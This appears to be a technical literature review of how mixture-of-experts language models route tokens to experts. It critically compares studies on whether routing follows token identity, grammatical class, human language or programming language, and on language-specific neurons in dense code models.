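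They also listed the ten most common tokens for each expert. Related words often appeared in the same list. Expert 31 had "can", "will" and "would", and expert 30 had "have", "has" and "had". Expert 21, which seemed to specialise in code and mathematics, received "=", "and" and the newline especially often. These tokens are frequent in both kinds of text, so the expert seemed to specialise in code only because it received those particular tokens, as in the example of the false Java expert.

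### Routing that settles early

The team next compared versions of the model saved every 200 billion tokens. The distributions for "ed" and "an" overlapped almost completely from the first saved version to the last, even though the developers had meanwhile reduced the share of code and changed the training task from filling in gaps to ordinary next-token prediction. Xue and colleagues infer that the model learned its routing at or near the start of training. They suggest that once an expert has learned to process a token, sending that token to an unfamiliar expert would raise the loss so much that training restores the original routing.

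The saved versions don't show exactly when the change happened, because the first was saved after 200 billion tokens. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) examines earlier versions of a different model, an open general model with 64 experts per layer, eight of which process each token. It compares the model's routing during training with that of the finished model, token by token. After 1% of the training, or 20 billion tokens, up to about 60% of the selected experts already matched the final choice, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. After 40% of the training, the match reached about 80% in some layers. The first layer settled much more slowly than the others.

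Early settling is compatible with routing by token identity, but it is not evidence for token identity over context. A router could learn very early to distinguish `in` in a loop from `in` in a membership test, and keep doing so. Muennighoff and colleagues also took their measurement on web text rather than code.

Xue and colleagues nevertheless concluded that, if context hardly matters, a developer could remove the trainable router after the first phase of training and leave each token with its usual experts. Two years earlier, Zoph and colleagues had noted that models with fixed or random routing perform surprisingly well, and asked how this was possible if learned specialisation matters.

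### DeepSeek-MoE, Mixtral and upcycling

Xue and colleagues repeated OpenMoE's token test on two other general models. Individual tokens again went to a few experts in DeepSeek-MoE, but not in Mixtral. Like Wang and colleagues after them, they attribute this to upcycling, in which a model's experts begin as copies of parts of a dense model. Their evidence that Mixtral was made this way from Mistral 7B is a post on social media. They argue that copied experts are similar to one another, and that a dense model has already learned high-level features of text. Routers added to it can therefore use context from the start, whereas the routers of a model trained from scratch begin with little more than the tokens.

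If this is right, context-independent routing results from how a model is trained, and developers could avoid it. Xue and colleagues propose training a dense model on roughly the first 20% of the data and then converting it into a mixture of experts. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts hardly differ by source of text because the model was upcycled. Neither team tested its explanation by training the same model both ways and comparing the routing.

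### From a few experts to no context

OpenMoE's charts do not fully support the claim about context. They show that a token's occurrences concentrate on a few experts, but the choice among those experts could still depend on context. Suppose a router with 32 experts sends each token to one of them, and `return` goes equally often to experts 1, 2, 3 and 4. A chart for this token would have four tall bars and 28 empty places, and would look like strong specialisation. Yet knowing the token still leaves 2 of the original 5 bits of uncertainty about the expert. If Python's `return` always goes to expert 1 or 2 and Java's always to expert 3 or 4, the language provides one of those bits, the most that two equally common languages can provide. The chart would be identical if the language had no effect.

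To tell these cases apart, the team would have had to split each token's occurrences by context, for example by comparing "an" as an article with "an" in "another", but their charts combine all occurrences. An appendix extends the analysis to every token that occurs more than 128 times. Most of these tokens are distributed quite unevenly over the experts, and more unevenly than positions in the text are. This shows that "ed" and "an" are not isolated examples, but it also measures concentration, so it doesn't separate the cases either.

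The team's own lists suggest that context matters for at least some tokens. A strict lookup table would send every occurrence of a token to the same two experts, but the newline is among the ten most common tokens for more than two dozen of the 32 experts, and "ed" is on the lists of experts 28, 30 and 31. The lists don't show how strong the effect is, because the newline is so frequent that a small fraction of its occurrences could put it on many lists. But they do weaken the explanation of expert 21. The newline can't account for that expert's preference if nearly every expert receives it in quantity, so the "=" sign is a better candidate.

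Another limitation is that all the published charts come from the third of the four expert layers. Xue and colleagues say they saw no significant differences between layers, but Muennighoff and colleagues did in OLMoE. In that model, a token is more likely to go to one particular expert in later layers. Those layers also respond more to the token the model is about to predict than to the one it has just read. The prediction depends on the preceding text, so an expert that specialises in predicted tokens is responding to context. A chart that counts only the tokens being read would not show this.

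OLMoE also provides some of the better evidence for routing by token identity in code. Muennighoff and colleagues looked at the tokens from GitHub that reached a given expert at least eight times. For one expert, about 40% of these tokens were routed to it, as one of their eight experts, practically every time they occurred. This is much closer to a lookup table than anything in Mixtral. However, a token that occurs only a few times in a sample may come from a single project or file, where its context hardly changes.

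None of these studies compared the experts used for a token such as `in` or `return` in two programming languages. Xue and colleagues' examples are pieces of English words. Researchers who later varied the context of a single token found much larger effects. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), for example, 86% of the experts used for the word "bank" differed between texts about rivers and texts about finance.

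### Grammatical classes in six models

In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (December 2024), Antoine, Béchet and Langlais followed up the hint about syntax from Mixtral. They ran 5,000 English sentences, about 116,000 tokens, through six general models and labelled each token by part of speech, such as noun, verb or punctuation. For each class and layer, they found the $k$ experts that processed the most tokens of that class, where $k$ is the number of experts the router selects per token. They then calculated these experts' share of the class and averaged it over all layers and 13 classes.

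| Model | Experts selected | Share of the favourite experts | Share under even use | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 0.82 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 0.75 |

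In every model, the experts that received the most tokens of a word class received far more of them than they would have if the tokens had been spread evenly. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because some experts receive many tokens of all kinds, and picking the busiest experts afterwards guarantees a share at or above the even level. But Antoine and colleagues separately measured the experts' mixes of word classes and found that they differed from the mix in the whole text, which heavy overall use can't explain.

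Punctuation was the most concentrated of the 13 classes in all six models. On average, the experts it was most often routed to received between 57% and 66% of it. This is relevant to code, which contains many brackets, commas and similar symbols. But English punctuation consists mostly of a few marks, such as the comma and the full stop, while nouns are spread over thousands of vocabulary entries. A router that chose experts by token alone would therefore concentrate punctuation more than nouns.

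The results also complicate the upcycling explanation. Mixtral's experts do respond to grammatical class, so they are more specialised than Xue and colleagues' charts suggested. And the experts' mixes of word classes differed most from the text as a whole in Qwen1.5-MoE, which is also upcycled, and least in DBRX and Mixtral. DBRX and Mixtral select a quarter of their experts for each token, whereas Qwen1.5-MoE selects one in fifteen. An expert that processes a quarter of all tokens can't have as unusual a mix as one that processes a fifteenth. The number and size of the experts may explain part of what the two teams attributed to upcycling in Mixtral.

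In a second experiment, Antoine and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech using only its path, the list of experts it used in each layer. Accuracy ranged from 0.75 for OLMoE to 0.89 for Phi-3.5-MoE, so the paths carry grammatical information. In three of the models, removing the early layers from the path reduced accuracy more than removing the late ones, which suggests that the early layers carry more information about what kind of token it is.

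But that information need not come from the sentence. A rule that looks up each word and gives its most common part of speech scored 0.91, higher than any of the networks. A router that used only token identity could therefore produce paths just as informative as those in the study. Antoine and colleagues also split the data by token, so the same words appeared in both the training and test data, and the network could learn a familiar word's usual path along with its class. Comparing the paths of a word such as "run" as a noun and as a verb would show whether the information comes from the sentence or from the word alone.

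## 2024 to 2025: code-specialised models give conflicting answers

The early studies all examined general models. Two teams then compared routing by programming language in mixture-of-experts models they had trained on code, and reached opposite conclusions. One saw no division by language, while the other described experts that favoured Java, or Rust and Ruby, or Python and Go. Both models are small and upcycled, with only a few experts per layer.

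### XFT: no visible pattern

In *XFT*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from DeepSeek-Coder-Base 1.3B, a dense code model. They made eight copies of the feed-forward network in each layer, turned one copy into a shared expert, and trained the result on 110,000 coding instructions with answers. For each token, the router selects five of the seven other experts. They used the mixture only as an intermediate step, and later averaged the experts into a dense model of the original size.

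Before doing so, they recorded the routing while the model solved Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark and Java, JavaScript, C++, PHP, Swift and Rust problems from MultiPL-E. Ding and colleagues charted each expert's share of the selections in layers 0, 11 and 23 (the first, a middle one and the last). If the router used the seven experts equally, each share would be 14.3%. They saw no obvious pattern by programming language in any of the three layers, and noted that this agreed with the findings for Mixtral and OpenMoE.

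However, the chart could have missed a fairly strong preference. Every token uses five different experts, so even if the router chose one expert for every Java token, that expert's share of Java selections would rise only from 14.3% to 20%. Any two tokens also share at least three of their five experts, whatever their languages. An expert never chosen for Java would stand out with a share of zero, but a milder preference would be hard to see. The chart also counts selections without their weights, so an expert that usually ranks first for Java and fifth for Python looks the same in both. If the counts include the English description at the start of each problem, they make the languages look more alike than the code alone would.

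The weighting of the shared expert may also have kept the experts similar. Its weight is one minus the highest of the seven softmax weights. If all seven were equal, the shared expert would get 6/7 of the total weight and each of the five selected experts only 1/35. The routed experts have a large effect on the output only where one of the softmax weights is high.

The merged model provides indirect evidence that the router's choices mattered little. It passes every token through the same weighted average of all eight experts, yet it solved 67.1% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, compared with 65.2% for the mixture. Its average over the six other languages was practically the same as the mixture's (37.9% and 37.5%). It scored 32.1% on Rust, up from the mixture's 30.6%, although averaging the experts should have lowered the score if one of them had held knowledge useful only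 for Rust tokens. The routed experts had still learned something useful, because a model built from the shared expert alone solved only 63.4% of HumanEval.

### MultiPL-MoE: two routers and a list of preferences

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPL-MoE*, upcycled Qwen1.5-1.8B, a general dense model, and trained it on 3.3 billion tokens of code. They wanted to teach it Rust, Go and Ruby, in which it could solve almost no problems, while preserving its ability in Python, Java and C++. Rust, Go and Ruby supplied 90% of the training tokens. Only the new experts and routers changed during training.

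Each layer contains two mixtures of experts, and the model combines their outputs. In the token-level mixture, one shared expert processes every token, and an ordinary router also sends each token to one of five others. A load-balancing loss discourages uneven use of the experts.

The segment-level mixture uses expert-choice routing, in which experts select their inputs rather than the reverse. The model cuts the text into segments of equal length, averages the token vectors within each segment, and scores these averages for six further experts. Each expert then takes the ten segments in the batch for which its score is highest. A segment gets one expert on average, but it can get several or none. Because every expert processes the same number of segments, a preference can appear only in which segments it takes, and that depends partly on which other segments are in the batch. Qiu and colleagues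 point out that a drawback of expert-choice routing in general is that it uses scores from the whole sequence, including text that a model has not yet written when it generates code.

Wang, Han and colleagues chart how often the router selects each token-level expert in layers 1, 12 and 24. They describe the preferences in the first and last layers as follows:

| Routed expert | Layer 1 | Layer 24 |
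|---|---|---|
| 2 | mostly Java | object-oriented languages |
| 3 | Rust and Ruby | object-oriented languages |
| 4 | Python and C++ | no significant preference |
| 5 | none mentioned | Rust and Go |
| 6 | only Python and Go | no significant preference |

In layer 12, the frequencies are mostly around 0.20, which is what an even split would give, since each token goes to one of five routed experts. The middle layer therefore shows no clear preference for any language, as in XFT. The two studies disagree only about the first and last layers.

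Expert 3 favours Rust and Ruby in layer 1 and object-oriented languages in layer 24. These findings are compatible because experts with the same number in different layers are separate networks. Other statements conflict. Wang, Han and colleagues write that Ruby and Go have balanced expert use in all layers, which they attribute to the difficulty of representing languages with little training data. But they also report that Expert 3 favours Ruby and Expert 6 favours Go in the first layer, and that Expert 5 favours Go in the last. They describe the missing preferences of Experts 4 and 6 as a matter of statistical significance but don't name a test.

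The balanced expert use in Ruby and Go may have a simpler explanation. These two languages and Rust supplied nine tenths of the training tokens, so the load-balancing loss acted mainly on them. It had much less influence on Python, Java and C++, just as OpenMoE's load-balancing loss had little influence on Japanese and Chinese.

The segment-level results are harder still to interpret. For each language and layer, the team lists the two segments that the experts selected most often:

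| Layer | Python | Java | C++ | Rust | Go | Ruby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 3 | 12, 5 | 14, 10 | 5, 2 | 1, 5 | 8, 4 |
| 12 | 3, 11 | 5, 15 | 10, 14 | 6, 2 | 1, 5 | 8, 4 |
| 24 | 9, 13 | 2, 14 | 6, 15 | 11, 15 | 16, 13 | 9, 13 |

A segment's number is its position in the sample, so segment 9 of a Python program and segment 9 of a Ruby program may have nothing else in common. An expert's preference for one position could reflect where function bodies begin in the samples or how long the programs are, so we can't infer from it which language the expert handles.

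The accompanying text also contradicts the list. It gives segments 5, 9, 12 and 16 as the main choices in layer 24, with 5 and 9 typical of Python, Java and C++, and 12 and 16 typical of Rust, Go and Ruby. The row for that layer does not include segments 5 or 12, and it shows segment 9 for Ruby as well as Python. The team also treats the matching pairs in layers 1 and 12 for C++, Go and Ruby as a sign of consistency across languages, but each language has its own pair, which is the same in both layers.

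The segment-level experts seem to help the model. Its scores in Rust, Go and Ruby total 26.7 percentage points with them and 16.8 without them. Wang, Han and colleagues conclude that these experts capture the syntax of particular languages. But extra experts could improve the scores without dividing the work by language, and when the team also removed the shared expert, the total rose from 16.8 to 22.5.

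Above all, the study doesn't control for differences in token mix between languages. It compares each expert's share of the tokens in each language, the same comparison that produced the false Java expert. So expert 2 in layer 1 may respond to Java itself or only to braces and semicolons.

### Models with assigned languages

Some designers avoid the question by choosing which module handles each language. Zong, Deng and Nie (2025), in *Mix-of-Language-Experts Architecture for Multilingual Programming*, also began with DeepSeek-Coder-Base 1.3B, but kept its original weights fixed and added adapters, pairs of small matrices that adjust a layer's output. One adapter serves all code, another serves natural language, and eight more each serve a single programming language.

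The model has no learned router. During training, each token has a language label that determines its adapter. When the model writes an answer, it switches to the Python adapter after opening a code block marked as Python, and back to the natural-language adapter when the block ends. A chart of adapter use by language would show a perfect match, but only because the designers assigned the adapters by language.

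Zong and colleagues also activated the wrong adapters to test whether each contains different knowledge. On average, most of the wrong adapters made the model worse at summarising and writing code. The Go and Python adapters were exceptions, and the C++ and Go adapters could replace each other without loss. The team suggests that Go resembles several other languages, and that the Python adapter had the most training data.

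Separate language adapters brought only a small benefit. The standard version solved 31.3% of the code-writing problems, while a version that gave all the adapter capacity for code to the common adapter solved 30.1%. For summaries, the figures were 23.8% and 22.5%. Much of what this model needs for one programming language is evidently useful for the others too, so a strict division by language would do little to improve a router that learned freely.

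Pham, Lang and Le-Cong (2026) chose a compromise between assigned and learned routing in *FPMoE*. They fine-tuned three copies of a dense code model, one each on Haskell, OCaml and Scala, and used the copies' feed-forward networks as three routed experts. A fourth copy, trained on all three languages, became the shared expert. The router started from random values and learned during joint training. It selects two of the three routed experts for each token, so a Haskell token always uses the OCaml expert, the Scala expert or both. Each routed expert is named after the language it was first fine-tuned on, but joint training can change what it does.

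Pham and colleagues chose this design because they believe that languages interfere with one another in a dense model. Their results for a 3-billion-parameter dense model support this only for OCaml. When they trained it on all three languages instead of OCaml alone, its OCaml score fell from 3.2% to 1.0%. The Scala score was nearly the same either way (11.1% and 11.7%), and the Haskell score was higher after mixed training (4.5%) than after training on Haskell alone (3.4%).

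### Why XFT and MultiPL-MoE differ

The number of experts explains part of the disagreement. If a layer has $N$ routed experts and selects $k$ of them, each expert receives $1/N$ of the selections under even routing and can receive at most $1/k$. An expert's share can therefore be at most $N/k$ times the even share. This limit is 7/5, or 1.4, in XFT and 5 in the token-level mixture of MultiPL-MoE. An equally strong tendency to route Java to certain experts would therefore be much easier to see in MultiPL-MoE than in XFT.

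Both models are upcycled, so upcycling alone can't explain the difference. It may explain why specialisation is weak in XFT, since Zong and colleagues say that upcycling commonly produces very similar experts. But the two models were trained differently after upcycling. XFT was trained for four passes over about 0.3 billion tokens of instruction data, and all its weights could change. MultiPL-MoE was trained on 3.3 billion tokens, mostly in languages that were nearly new to it, and only its experts and routers could change. This gave its experts more opportunity to become different from one another. Neither team tested this explanation by varying the training while keeping the architecture the same.

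The choice of sequences over which the load-balancing loss is computed could also matter. A loss computed over a few sequences in one language penalises any division of the experts by language, as in the multilingual model of Zoph and colleagues. The same division can go unpenalised when the loss is computed over a large batch of mixed languages.

Qiu and colleagues explain why narrow balancing is common. Developers spread a large batch over many processors, and standard software computes the loss separately on each small part, which usually contains only a few sequences, often from a single domain. They propose sharing the counts of tokens per expert among the processors before computing the loss, which requires sending just one number per expert.

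They also checked whether the benefit comes from the variety of the text or from counting more tokens. In one version, they calculated expert use from a random sample of the whole batch, with only as many tokens as one small part. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 8.167 with balancing over small parts, 8.038 with balancing over the whole batch and 8.041 with the random sample. Variety therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Weakening the penalty on small parts helped far less, lowering perplexity to 8.154 at best.

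The timing of the change also mattered. In longer runs of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.383 with balancing over two sequences throughout and 7.199 with balancing over 512. Switching from two to 512 after 10,000 steps achieved just over half of this improvement, and switching after 50,000 steps achieved only a third. The team attributes this to routers settling early. If so, further training on code may not undo the effects of balancing over few sequences in a general model's original training.

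When load was balanced over the whole batch, the router favoured certain experts for code and others for Chinese text, with almost no overlap. But Qiu and colleagues treated code as a single domain, and they acknowledge that they studied only how often experts were selected. Their experiments also can't settle the disagreement between XFT and MultiPL-MoE, because Ding and colleagues mention no load-balancing loss for XFT, and Wang, Han and colleagues define MultiPL-MoE's over a batch without saying whether that means all 64 sequences or only those on one processor.

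That leaves token mix, and two measures from *OLMoE* show how it could create a preference. Domain specialisation is the fraction of a source's tokens that reach a given expert, and vocabulary specialisation is the fraction of a vocabulary entry's occurrences that do. The two are related. If $N_D$ is the number of tokens in source $D$, $N_{x,D}$ the number of those that are token $x$, and a subscript $e$ restricts the count to tokens that reach expert $e$, then

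$$\frac{N_{e,D}}{N_D} = \sum_x \frac{N_{x,D}}{N_D} \cdot \frac{N_{e,x,D}}{N_{x,D}}$$

The first fraction on the right is how common the token is in that source. The second is how often the router sends the token to the expert in that source. If the router uses only token identity, the second fraction is the same in every source, so all differences between sources come from the first, as with the false Java expert.

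OLMoE's own experts show the same connection between sources and vocabulary. In layer 7, text from GitHub and scientific papers from arXiv often activate the same experts. One of these, Expert 4, handles measurement terms such as "GHz" and "pixels", which are common in papers and probably also in code that computes with measurements. Another expert in that layer specialises in words for family members and is among the most active for books. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that specialisation by domain and by vocabulary are closely linked, because each domain has its own distribution of words. An expert can therefore be active in code because it handles particular tokens that appear there, even if it doesn't specialise in code.

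XFT offers few possible choices and MultiPL-MoE does not control for token mix, which is enough to explain the conflict. XFT's flat chart is weak evidence against a moderate preference for certain languages, and MultiPL-MoE's uneven chart is weak evidence for one.

### No comparable study of the large code models

A literature search found no comparison of expert routing across programming languages for Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 or Ling-Coder (a code model from the Chinese company Ant Group), though one may exist.

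The closest data come from general models. Sharma and colleagues recorded which experts Qwen3.5-35B-A3B used while translating programs from C++ to Python, and later between other pairs of languages. They divided the tokens into the prompt, the model's reasoning and its final answer. The model used a broad range of experts for reasoning and a narrower range for the answer, with many experts used for both.

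This comparison is by phase, not by language. The prompt contains C++ and the answer contains Python, so a difference between them could come from the languages or from the switch from reading code to writing it. Translations in the opposite direction would help separate the two, because an expert that handles Python should be active in the answer when the model translates into Python and in the prompt when it translates from Python.

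Sharma and colleagues also found that in the related general model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the gap between the highest and second-highest routing weights is largest near the middle of the 40 layers. It reaches about 0.024 around layer 20, compared with about 0.006 in layer 37. This is consistent with the even shares in the middle layer of MultiPL-MoE, because a router can have a large gap for every token and still use all its experts equally within each language. Even shares are therefore no reason to ignore the middle layers of a larger model.

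It would be risky to extend the results from XFT and MultiPL-MoE to the large code models, which have far more experts and select a much smaller fraction of them:

| Model | Routed experts selected per token | Largest possible increase over an even share |
|---|---|---|
| XFT, before merging | 5 of 7 | 1.4 times |
| MultiPL-MoE, token level | 1 of 5 | 5 times |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 11 times |
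| Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct | 8 of 160 | 20 times |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 10 of 512 | 51 times |

An expert in Qwen3-Coder-Next could therefore favour one language much more strongly than any expert in XFT. The large models may also have had looser balancing. Several members of Alibaba's Qwen team helped propose balancing over the whole batch, so the team may have used it for its later code models. Both differences make language-specific experts more plausible in the large models than in the two small ones, but neither is evidence that such experts exist.

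## 2025 to 2026: evidence from human languages and from dense code models

Nobody seems to have mapped routing by programming language in the large code models, so the best remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from mixture-of-experts models that process human languages and from dense models that process code. In both, layers near the middle tend to process different languages similarly. How far this applies to Python and Java depends largely on how many tokens they share.

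### The same passages in 13 languages

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared routing in English with routing in 12 other languages in four general models: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. They used texts from FLORES-200, which contains the same passages in every language, so differences in subject can't explain differences in routing.

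For each passage and layer, they averaged the router's softmax weights over all tokens, which gives a distribution over the experts. They then measured how far the distribution for a translation was from the one for the English version. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, divided by an upper limit:

$$D = \frac{H(\bar q) - \bar H}{\log E - \bar H}$$

Here $\bar q$ is the average of the two distributions, $\bar H$ is the average of their entropies, and $E$ is the number of experts. The entropy of a distribution over $E$ experts is at most $\log E$, so $D$ runs from 0 to 1. The division matters because routers concentrate on fewer experts in later layers, which tends to raise the raw divergence regardless of which languages are compared.

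In Qwen3-30B-A3B, $D$ was high in the first layers, low in the middle and high again at the end for every language. The other models followed this U shape less closely. In gpt-oss-20b, $D$ was higher in the first layers than in the last. Phi-3.5-MoE used the same few experts for all languages in its first layer, which the team could not explain. OLMoE, trained mainly on English, showed the U clearly only for French and Chinese, which it handles reasonably well.

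For two equally weighted languages, the numerator of $D$ equals $I(E;L)$, the information that the language provides about the expert, so $D$ has the same weakness. The layer with the false Java expert, which routes by token alone, would score 0.097/0.233, or 0.42. Bengali and English have few tokens in common, so the high divergence in the first and last layers could come from the difference in vocabulary.

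The low divergence in the middle layers is more informative, because the router uses similar experts there even though the vocabularies are just as different. This suggests that it responds to something a passage and its translation share. A lookup table could produce the same pattern only if it assigned words and their translations to the same experts. Similar totals don't prove that the router does this for individual words, but the totals were most similar for the languages in which the models scored best on reading comprehension. The correlation between divergence and reading comprehension was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers and weaker in gpt-oss-20b, between −0.40 and −0.60.

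Bandarkar and colleagues also tested whether languages can share these experts. They identified maths experts, which process a much larger fraction of the tokens in English maths problems than in general English text. They raised those experts' scores in the middle layers while the models solved maths problems in ten other languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they added half a standard deviation to the scores of 22 experts in layers 8 to 35 of 48, and average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0%. It rose by 1.4 percentage points in Phi-3.5-MoE and 2.6 in gpt-oss-20b, though the team tuned the method for each model. Accuracy in English fell slightly in all three, so using maths experts more does not in itself improve results. Extending the intervention slightly beyond the middle layers made the models worse.

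Medical and mathematical texts diverged most from general text in the middle layers, though less than languages did in the first and last layers. If code behaves like these subjects, the middle layers would separate code from prose but not Python from Java.

### Language-exclusive experts

Chen and colleagues studied ten human languages in Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each layer, they listed the 15 of 128 experts that each language used most often. They called a listed expert exclusive if one language accounted for at least 40% of its routing frequencies summed across the ten languages, and shared otherwise. An equal split would give each language 10%. "Exclusive" is still a strong word, because more than half of such an expert's use can come from the other nine languages.

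Exclusive experts were common in the early and late layers and rare in the middle, where shared experts dominated. To find out what the exclusive experts do, the team prevented the router from choosing a language's own exclusive experts in five layers at a time. The table shows averages over eight languages for a set of maths problems:

| Layers with exclusive experts blocked | Correct answers | Answers in the right language |
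|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| 0–4 | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| 22–26 | 83.6% | 90.6% |
| 43–47 | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Blocking experts in the early layers damaged comprehension, most of all in Swahili, where accuracy fell from 54.8% to 6.8%. Blocking experts in the late layers often made the model answer in a mixture of languages. For French, the share of answers in the right language fell from 88.0% to 3.6%. Blocking another language's experts had little effect in either case, so the experts matter mainly to the languages Chen and colleagues assigned them to. Blocking experts in the middle layers had a small effect, but this result is harder to interpret because those layers have few exclusive experts to block.

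The study is inconsistent about which languages have the most exclusive experts. The main text names the dominant languages, English and Chinese, while an appendix names the low-resource languages.

A code model might have late experts that keep it writing Rust instead of Java. But the late experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B may specialise in producing French tokens, since French and English answers consist of different tokens and OLMoE's later layers respond strongly to the token the model is about to predict. In that case, a code model would have less need of separate late experts for programming languages that share many tokens.

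### Vocabulary overlap and routing

Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, compared routing with vocabulary directly. They trained OLMoE further on 35 billion tokens of text in seven languages, then measured its routing in those seven and seven others. The non-English languages spread over more experts, and the divergence between languages grew mainly in the last layers, whereas the researchers had expected the router to separate the languages more and more. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Qwen3-Coder-Next also began as general models, so further training on code may have changed their last layers most, but nobody has checked.

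For each pair of languages, the team calculated the overlap between the vocabulary entries that appear in parallel Bible chapters. The more tokens two languages shared, the less their routing diverged in the final layer (rank correlation −0.56). Similarity in syntax, sound system, language family or geography predicted routing less well, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.46. Hindi and Marathi share about 90% of their tokens and use very similar experts. English and Dutch belong to the same family but share only about 9%, and their routing differs much more.

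The overlap depends on both the languages and the tokenizer. OLMoE's tokenizer has only about 50,000 entries and is used mostly for English text, so it probably splits Hindi and Marathi into single characters or even bytes, which the two languages share because they use the same script.

Routing by token identity would produce this pattern, although a correlation of −0.56 leaves most of the variation unexplained. The result suggests that shared tokens may also explain why Chen and colleagues found similar routing for related languages, such as Russian and Ukrainian, in the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They concluded that the router follows language families, but related languages often share a script, and therefore tokens. Comparing the experts for the same token in Hindi and in Marathi would help to separate the two explanations.

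Khandelwal and colleagues found the lowest divergence in OLMoE's first layer, so their profile rises towards the last layers instead of forming a U. They did not correct the divergence for entropy, which may explain part of the difference. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) challenges the usual division more generally and argues that language-specific features are found throughout the model. It looks at strings that could be either Portuguese or Spanish, which is closer to the case of code.

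Even closely related languages are not routed identically. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026), which covers Qwen3-30B-A3B and Phi-3.5-MoE, reports an expert overlap of 0.741 between Spanish and French and 0.243 between English and Chinese. The overlap is 0.95 between two halves of the text in a single language and 0.011 by random choice.

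### Neurons for one programming language

The feed-forward networks in a dense model consist of neurons, each of which computes one number from the hidden state. Although a dense model has no router, researchers can test whether a neuron responds to one language, much as they do for an expert.

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, studied CodeLlama 7B, a code model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a general one. They estimated how often each neuron was active in English and in 11 programming languages, and looked for neurons whose activity was concentrated in one or two of these languages. Most such neurons were in the early layers, but those exclusive to a single programming language tended to be in the late layers. Neurons specific to Java or C#, which resemble several other languages, were hard to find.

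Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, tried the same selection method on Llama-3.1-8B and found it unreliable. When they switched off the neurons it selected for Java, the model solved slightly more Java problems (51.5%, up from 49.4%). They suspected that the keywords, operators and variable names that programming languages share had skewed the selection.

They therefore scored each neuron $n$ for each language $L$ by its activity and its influence on the model's predictions:

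$$\mathrm{PLS}(n,L) = \text{average over programs in } L \text{ of } |a_n| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial a_n}\right|$$

Here $a_n$ is the neuron's activation, and the loss is the error in predicting the program's tokens. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score there is at least 1.5 times its score in any other language and ranks among the top 1%. The team covered C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript, and also tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a dense code model. The table gives the percentage of problems in the neurons' own language that the model solved within three attempts:

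| Model and language | Neurons removed | Before | After | After removing as many random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Go | 315 | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Java | 1,008 | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 4,656 | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Go | 6,110 | 71.3 | 4.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Java | 1,809 | 76.8 | 40.2 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Python | 9,400 | 76.8 | 43.9 | 54.9 |

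The Go results are strong, especially in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing 315 neurons nearly eliminated Go performance and left Python almost intact. The Python result in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is much weaker, since removing random neurons caused a loss about two thirds as large. The effects are also not always limited to one language. Removing the Python neurons from Llama-3.1-8B reduced its JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, but removing them from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B hardly changed its JavaScript score.

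The new score doesn't control for token mix either. As with the false Java expert, a neuron that responds only to `:=` could qualify as a Go neuron because that token is common in Go and rare in the other four languages.

### Layers that represent code across languages

Yin and colleagues looked for representations that don't depend on the programming language. They averaged each program's hidden states into one vector per layer, then compared the vectors for solutions to the same problem in different languages. Similarity was at or near its highest around the middle of each model, in layers 8 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and 31 to 43 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The vectors in these layers also changed little when the team replaced all variable names with random strings.

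Unrelated programs can also have similar vectors, so *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) takes the similarity of randomly matched programs as a baseline and subtracts it from the similarity of solutions to the same problem.

Yin and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each layer to recognise a token's grammatical role from its hidden state. Its accuracy was high in the early layers, lowest at layer 9 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 36 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and higher again towards the end. Routers are also linear, so in a mixture-of-experts model with similar hidden states, the middle routers would be less able to separate tokens by grammatical role than the first and last ones. The team says its findings may not extend to mixture-of-experts models.

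The layer numbers don't transfer from one model to another. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) examined two dense code models on more than 50 constructs each in Python and Rust. He compared the neurons active for a construct, such as a `for` loop, with those active when its keyword appeared in a comment, string or variable name. Neurons specific to the construct stood out most around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but in layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B.

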